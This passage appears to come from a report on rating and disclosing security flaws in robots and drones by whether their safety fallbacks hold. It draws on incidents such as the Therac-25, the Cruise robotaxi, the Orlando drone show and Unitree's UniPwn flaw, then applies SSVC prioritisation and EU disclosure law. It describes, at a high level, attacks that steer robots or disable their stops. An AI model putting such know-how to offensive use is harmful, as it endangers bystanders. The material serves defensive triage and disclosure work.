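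Triton also shows that an attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, can study the response to an incident. After August, the attackers broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

### Drone accidents investigated in 2025

A drone seriously injured a child at a drone show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a fleet of 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one flew towards the audience and hit the child in the face and chest.

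The fallback was a geofence, a programmed boundary meant to keep the drones away from people. The rotation put the geofence too close to the audience, and the crew had set it to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. Mistakes during set-up both created the hazard and weakened the protection against it. The pilot could have paused the show but judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish.

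In another accident that month, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone lost engine power in flight at Pendleton, Oregon. Nobody was hurt. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB entry, lists the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication after a software update.

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors (the two switches and a lidar) agreed, so one false lidar reading would not have been enough. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, much as AECL had left hardware protection out of the Therac-25.

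The comparison is weaker than the one between the Therac machines because nobody has shown that the same error occurred harmlessly on an MK27. Amazon denies that the old switches would have prevented the crashes and says it has since added other sensor inputs to prevent false readings, according to Unmanned Airspace.

### Rating the fallback before the accident

After any injury, someone can argue that the fallback must have failed because it did not prevent the injury. If that argument is accepted, no accident could count against the threshold. A fairer test is to rate each machine on what an assessor could have learned before the accident, assuming an attacker could trigger the same error.

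| Machine | What an assessor could have found | Level | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-20 | Separate circuits keep the beam off | 3 | None from this bug |
| Therac-25 | Mostly software protection; the shut-off acts too late | 5 | Two deaths from this bug |
| Uber test car | Two braking systems restricted or off; one operator, with no early alert | 4 or 5 | One death |
| Cruise robotaxi | Emergency stop and pullover both work | 3 | Serious injury |
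| Triton's target | Attackers can reach the safety controllers through the network | 4 | None reported |
| MK30 | No physical check that the drone has landed | 4 | None |
| Orlando drones | A geofence protects the audience | 3 | Serious injury |

The level 4 cases without injuries are consistent with the scale, but the Cruise and Orlando cases are not. In both, an assessor who checked only that the fallback existed and worked as designed would have rated the flaw too low.

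A more careful assessor might have caught these problems by asking what the robotaxi's pullover does if the car is wrong about where a person is, and by checking the Orlando geofence's position and settings on the day. But these checks are much easier to think of after an accident, so the table probably makes the threshold look better than it is.

Tests can reveal problems with safety fallbacks earlier. In February 2025, Amazon staff tested the MK30 drone's contingency landing by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above it. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) records a collision and substantial damage to the drone, but no injuries.

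### Stops that work seldom produce a report

Accident records overrepresent failed fallbacks because people usually have no reason to investigate a successful stop. Another MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, then made what Amazon called a "safe contingent landing". Amazon reported the incident and the aviation regulator looked into it, but the NTSB decided not to investigate, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

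The effect on the statistics can be large. Let $p$ be the probability that a fallback fails when needed, $r_f$ the share of failures that reach the record and $r_s$ the share of successful stops that do. The proportion of recorded events in which the fallback failed is then

$$\frac{p\,r_f}{p\,r_f + (1-p)\,r_s}.$$

Suppose a fallback fails once in 1,000 demands, and that the record includes 90% of failures but only 0.1% of successes. A million demands would produce 900 reports of failure and 999 of success. Failures would make up 47% of the reports, although the fallback fails in only 0.1% of demands.

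Some failures are also missing from the record. A broken emergency stop causes no accident if nobody has needed it, and companies do not always disclose failures that do cause accidents. AECL staff told the Tyler hospital that they knew of no overdoses, although the company had surely heard about the one in Hamilton. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections probably interfered in three meetings. Nobody pointed out the dragging in the company's briefings to the regulators.

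Accident records therefore cannot establish how often fallbacks fail, or how much more often people are hurt when they do. They are better evidence of how a failure leads to harm. The Therac comparison is less affected by this bias because Borger looked for the bug on a machine that had hurt nobody. The blown fuses had seemed a minor annoyance for years, but each one meant the interlocks had kept the beam off.

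## Using the levels for triage and disclosure

A robot maker that receives a report of a flaw must decide how urgent it is, what owners should do in the meantime and how much to publish. It has to make these decisions before anyone is hurt, often relying on a finder who tested a single machine.

### Five questions for a new report

A maker can collect the facts for a rating by asking these questions in order:

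1. What does the outsider gain? A map, a video feed and a password are all information, but the password may open the controls.
2. Can the outsider move the machine, or stop it where stopping is dangerous?
3. Has anyone tested the fallback while the attack was running? An ordinary safety certificate does not answer this, because the attack may reach the stop itself.
4. Who is near the machine? Makers seldom know every site, so they should assume the most crowded setting they sell the robot for.
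5. How many machines share the flaw, and can one attacker reach them all?

The finder's report usually covers what the outsider gains and whether the machine moves. The maker and the owners have to supply the rest. The assessor then applies the test for each level, starting at level 5 and working down.

The number of machines a flaw affects changes its urgency but not its severity level. VicOne's *From Perception to Action* describes a flaw, disclosed in August 2025, in the management platform of Pudu Robotics, whose delivery robots work in restaurants, hotels and hospitals. The platform reportedly checked that users had logged in, but not whether they were allowed to control a particular robot. A flaw like this can expose a whole fleet, though the maker can fix it centrally.

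### From a level to a priority

SSVC, CERT/CC's decision tree, can turn these answers into a priority. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* describes the version for suppliers, in which an assessor chooses a value for each of four inputs.

| Input | Values | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public demonstration, active attacks | A separate check of public reports |
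| Utility to an attacker | Laborious, efficient, super effective | Whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how valuable each target is |
| Technical impact | Partial, total | What the outsider gains and can move |
| Public safety impact | Minimal, significant | The state of the fallback and who is nearby |

The result is one of four priorities. "Defer" means no work at present, "scheduled" means a fix during regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means taking staff off other projects, and "immediate" means using all available resources.

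A change from minimal to significant safety impact raises the priority in 15 of the 18 possible combinations of the other three inputs. In the remaining three, the priority is already out-of-cycle or immediate. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* counts the loss of a safety margin as significant even if nobody is hurt, so a flaw that rises from level 3 to level 4 usually gets a higher priority.

The five levels do not match SSVC exactly. If a human operator can keep the robot safe only with full attention and effort, the safety impact is already significant under SSVC, but the flaw stays at level 3 on the five levels as long as the operator can cope. The Uber crash is a good reason to prefer SSVC's stricter standard for relying on human operators.

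The tree has no input for the number of machines affected, but CERT/CC lets teams set their own priority for any combination of answers if they document the choice and apply it consistently. A manufacturer could therefore raise a flaw's priority by one step when the flaw affects a large fleet.

SSVC doesn't attach dates to these priorities, but the US cybersecurity agency does in a directive it issued to federal agencies in June (CISA, 2026). CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the possible deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade. The examples below use 3 days for immediate, 14 for out-of-cycle and 60 for scheduled. This pairing is only a suggestion, and a maker with a different release schedule could choose other periods.

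### Three reports worked through

The three reports are invented. In each case, nobody has published a working attack or used one.

In the first report, a robot vacuum's cloud service lets any customer download maps of other people's homes. An attacker cannot move the vacuum, so the flaw is level 1. The attacker could automate the downloads, but each home is a small target, so the flaw's utility is "efficient". Combined with partial technical impact and minimal safety impact, this gives a priority of "scheduled". The separate privacy assessment may justify a faster response. If the leak caused widespread psychological harm, the safety impact under SSVC would be significant and the priority would rise to "out-of-cycle".

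The next report concerns a hotel delivery robot that a stranger can steer over the internet. When someone comes close, a laser scanner cuts the motor power through separate wiring. The maker runs the attack 29 times with a dummy in the robot's path, and the robot stops in time on every run. This shows with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than one time in ten under this attack. The flaw is level 3, and its priority is "scheduled" because its utility is rated efficient, its technical impact total and its safety impact minimal.

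CERT/CC gives this combination as an example that another team might reasonably treat as out-of-cycle. If 3,000 robots share the flaw, the maker should choose the faster option. Suppose an attacker causes one dangerous movement in each robot, and one in ten uncaught movements injures someone. A stop that misses one demand in a thousand would allow 0.3 injuries on average, while one that misses one in ten would allow 30. Twenty-nine runs cannot distinguish these two stops, so the maker also needs to show from the wiring that the attack cannot reach the scanner or its power switch.

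In the last report, an intruder on the local network can disable a warehouse robot's proximity stop. The robot's ordinary navigation still avoids workers, so the flaw is level 4. It would be level 5 if the intruder could also steer the robot at them. Because the intruder gains total control of the safety controller and the safety impact is significant, the priority is out-of-cycle, no matter how laborious the attack is. A public demonstration of the attack would raise the priority to immediate.

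| | Leaked home map | Remote steering, working stop | Disabled proximity stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Interim measure | Block map downloads in the cloud the same day | Switch off remote driving | Within 3 days, take the safety controller off the network and test every stop; keep people away until then |
| Deadline for the fix | 60 days | 14 days, because of the fleet | 14 days; the interim measure stays until the fix works |
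| Who is told | Finder and affected owners; the privacy regulator if the law requires it | Finder and every hotel | Finder, every site directly, a coordinator and, where the law requires it, the product safety authority |
| What is published | Full details after the repair | Affected versions, consequence and stop test with the fix; method after most robots have it | Warning and interim measure once the sites know; method after they install the fix |

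The warehouse sites need a direct message because, as with the MiR robots, an owner who misses an advisory stays exposed. The sites also have to test every stop, since an intruder may have disabled one. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives an example of a measure that can reduce the safety impact, which is testing the physical barriers between robots and people, but warns that incorrectly installed barriers can increase that impact.

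The federal directive would allow the most time to fix the most dangerous of these flaws, the disabled stop. The directive sets deadlines based on whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether the system is reachable from public networks, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains total control. If the vacuum and the hotel robot are reachable from the internet, the steering flaw must be fixed within 3 days and the map leak within 14. The disabled stop can be left until the next major upgrade, because the warehouse network is private and the attack is hard to automate.

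None of these criteria concerns injury, although a guide from CISA (2022) counted the failure of a physical system's safety margins as "material" harm. CISA also recommends that other organisations follow the directive's approach. A warehouse that adopts it should add a question about physical harm.

CERT/CC's example tree for owners has a similar weakness. If the warehouse can keep operating, the disabled stop has a "medium" human impact. If the network is also restricted and the attack is hard to automate, the priority is only "scheduled", even after attackers begin to exploit the flaw. Robot owners should raise the priority themselves in such cases.

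### When nobody has tested the fallback

An assessor should record an untested fallback as unknown, because it needs a test rather than the repair that a failed one needs. If the assessor marks an untested stop as failed, engineers may redesign a stop that works, and if the assessor marks it as working, they may never test it.

CERT/CC's *Likely Decision Points and Relevant Data* argues against an "unknown" option because the priority assessors give it can hide an assumption. It recommends that assessors instead make a reasonable assumption from reliable past evidence and revise it when new evidence arrives. CISA's 2022 guide follows the same practice.

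The objection is sound, but it relies on past evidence, and little exists for robots because few disclosures include a test of the stop. An assessor can satisfy both concerns by recording the evidence and the assumption separately, for example "untested; treated as failed until the test on Friday".

The case for treating unknown as failed is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let $q$ be the probability that the attack defeats the fallback, $L$ the cost of trusting a fallback that has failed, and $B$ the cost of treating a working one as failed. Caution is worthwhile when

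$$qL > (1-q)B, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If misplaced trust is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/21 chance of failure, or about 5%. Few assessors could rule out a chance that high without a test. The rule also gives the maker a reason to run that test quickly.

The case against provisional level 4 ratings is that false alarms do more harm as they accumulate. The same engineers handle every report, so an unnecessary emergency can delay the repair of a stop that really has failed. If most reports are provisionally level 4, engineers can no longer use the level to prioritize them. A hurried change to a safety controller can also introduce a new fault.

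Separating interim measures from repairs can accommodate both arguments. Switching off remote control or keeping people at a distance often takes little work, so an untested fallback should trigger these measures just as a failed one would. When engineers are scarce, confirmed failures should come first for repair, and every provisional rating should have a test date.

### What makers ask of finders

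Finders could supply some of the missing evidence if makers asked for it. The table compares AgiBot's policy of 4 September 2026 and UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* with VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. AgiBot and UBTECH are Chinese makers of humanoid robots, and VicOne assigns CVE numbers to robot flaws.

| | AgiBot | UBTECH | VicOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | Within 5 business days | Within 5 working days | No period given |
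| Target for a fix | Fix or mitigation update within 90 days, where feasible | Patch within 90 days of initial confirmation | Coordinated with the maker; no period given |
| Impact requested | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | "Detailed information about the issue's impact" | Technical description and working demonstration |
| Field for physical consequence | None | None | None |
| Publication | By agreement with the finder | Finder stays silent until UBTECH issues an advisory | After a coordinated timeline |

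VicOne follows ISO/IEC 29147:2018, an international standard for vulnerability disclosure. VicOne's scope explicitly includes robots whose compromise could have physical effects, which makes the missing field more surprising. A finder can describe a physical danger to any of the three, and UBTECH's open wording leaves the most room to do so. But a finder who isn't asked about the stop may not think to test it.

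In the missing field, the finder could briefly state whether an outsider can move the robot, what should stop it, whether the finder tested that stop during the attack, and who might be nearby. "Not tested" would be an acceptable answer. Makers should also explain how to test safely, with the robot restrained and nobody within reach, because asking about the stop might otherwise encourage dangerous experiments. AgiBot promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but its conditions cover permission, data, services and timing, not bystanders. UBTECH forbids harm to users but makes no comparable legal promise.

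All three policies restrict help for old products. AgiBot stops providing fixes at the end of support, UBTECH permits research only during the support period, and VicOne excludes end-of-life products. Owners of discontinued robots need at least an interim measure. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Unitree Robotics A1* (2023) advised owners of a robot dog that was being discontinued to change the default network password and turn off network functions they did not need.

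### Publishing before a fix exists

Coordinated disclosure works well when the maker produces a fix, but finders, makers and coordinators disagree about how long to wait for one. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of publishing 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Under INCIBE's *CVE Assignment and publication*, the Spanish institute waits as long as the maker is working on a solution, but may publish after 60 days if the maker shows no adequate evidence of acting.

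The researchers who found UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, waited longer than either period before going public. According to the disclosure timeline from Austin Hackers Anonymous, they first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, and in July the company indicated that a fix might take years. IEEE RAS reports that Unitree stopped responding that month. The researchers went public on 20 September, 129 days after their first message.

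Publication gave owners useful advice to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated network. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes. Hackaday argues more generally that if private reporting fails, publication can alert people to a serious problem and to workarounds that the maker has not offered.

The finders' conduct can also be criticized. They released a working demonstration that restarted a robot, and one of them had posted the robots' built-in encryption keys online in July. Owners could have followed the same advice if neither had been published. Publicity did not lead to a quick repair either, since updates available on 7 October did not fix the flaw.

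Unitree's defence was weak too. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports the company's statement that its robots work offline by default, but being offline does not protect them from someone within Bluetooth range.

Unitree handled the G1 flaws of 2026 much better. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), it added the missing ownership check to its cloud service within about two months of the report and paid the finder, Laflamme, $5,000. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal, yet published on 27 August, when the cloud repair was in place but The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed the flaws. Publishing before a complete fix is therefore not always hostile.

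INCIBE's 2026 advisory on the Vision 60 is a harder case. It reported that outsiders could control the robot and lock out its operator, and that no solution existed. An INCIBE advisory nine months earlier had also reported no solution for other flaws in the robot. This information was useful to owners, who could keep people away from the robot or stop using it. But both advisories described the weaknesses in enough detail to help an attacker, and neither recommended an interim measure. INCIBE's own policy aims to give users some form of mitigation before publication.

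A simple calculation shows why that advice matters. Suppose publication multiplies the number of attempted attacks by $k$, and a share $f$ of owners protect their robots in response. Successful attacks fall only if

$$k(1-f) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad f > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

More than half the owners must act if attempts double, and more than four fifths if attempts rise fivefold. Leaving the method out of the notice should keep $k$ lower without reducing $f$. But attackers could use AI to fill in the gaps in a vague notice, and CISA warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. The calculation also leaves out the pressure on the maker, which may be the main benefit of publishing.

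CERT/CC says that announcing flaws needlessly may harm public safety when nobody is exploiting them, but that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often go public to force the maker to act. Its policy is to shorten the wait before publication for especially serious threats and extend it for changes that are hard to make. A defective safety controller may be both a serious threat and hard to change, which would give reasons for both a shorter and a longer wait.

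For levels 4 and 5, the best compromise is to publish the warning before the attack method. Owners need to know early that a stop may fail, because they can fence the robot off or turn it off without knowing how the attack works. The method can wait until a fix reaches most machines, or until an agreed deadline if the maker does nothing. At levels 1 to 3, waiting for the fix before publishing anything is usually easier to justify, except when owners could stop an ongoing privacy leak themselves.

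### Legal duties

Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to notify a national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of any actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in their products (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). This duty began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Makers file reports through an online service described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

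| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Main notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available | One month after the main notification |

*Cyber Resilience Act* (itcko, 2026) gives the 24-hour and 72-hour periods, which start when the maker becomes aware of the problem. A guide from cyberresilienceact.eu gives the deadlines for final reports.

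The duty to report a vulnerability depends on whether it has been exploited, not on how severe it is. A leak of home maps would trigger the 24-hour deadline if attackers had exploited it, but a level 5 flaw known only from a researcher's report would not. None of the three invented reports would trigger the deadline on the facts given, though makers can report voluntarily. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty also covers products already on the market and continues after support ends. A maker may therefore no longer have to fix an old robot but must still report attacks on it.

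Reporting a vulnerability to the authorities is not the same as publishing it. In exceptional cases, the response team that receives the report can delay sharing it with its counterparts, and the European Commission adopted further rules on such delays in December 2025. The Act's general requirements apply from 11 December 2027. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that they include having and enforcing a coordinated disclosure policy.

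The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, comes closer to the boundary between levels 3 and 4. As adopted and corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027 and requires safety-related control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. Makers who discover that a machine does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it as appropriate, and tell the authorities at once if it presents a risk. Makers should check the current consolidated text for later amendments.

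A dangerous product can be recalled without proof of an attack. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products where no more specific EU law covers the same risk. Under the regulation, product safety includes protection against malicious outsiders when an attack could affect safety. Makers must act on dangerous products, by recall if necessary, and authorities can order a recall. A level 5 flaw in a household robot could therefore lead to a recall before anyone exploits it, whereas a level 1 leak would normally fall under privacy law.

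China's GB/T 45502-2025 is a recommended national standard for the information security of service robots, in effect since 1 October 2025. According to VicOne's summary, the standard covers the robot, the device that operates it and the management system behind it, and requires checks that updates are authentic. An informative annex describes five levels of protection, with level 5 the strongest, whereas level 5 on the severity scale means a path to injury.

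*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, a position paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), argues that existing policies for industrial robots and driverless cars are insufficient for embodied AI as a whole. It recommends mandatory testing and certification. If the tests included an attack on the fallback, makers would have to establish before sale how it responds, which finders and owners now often have to guess.
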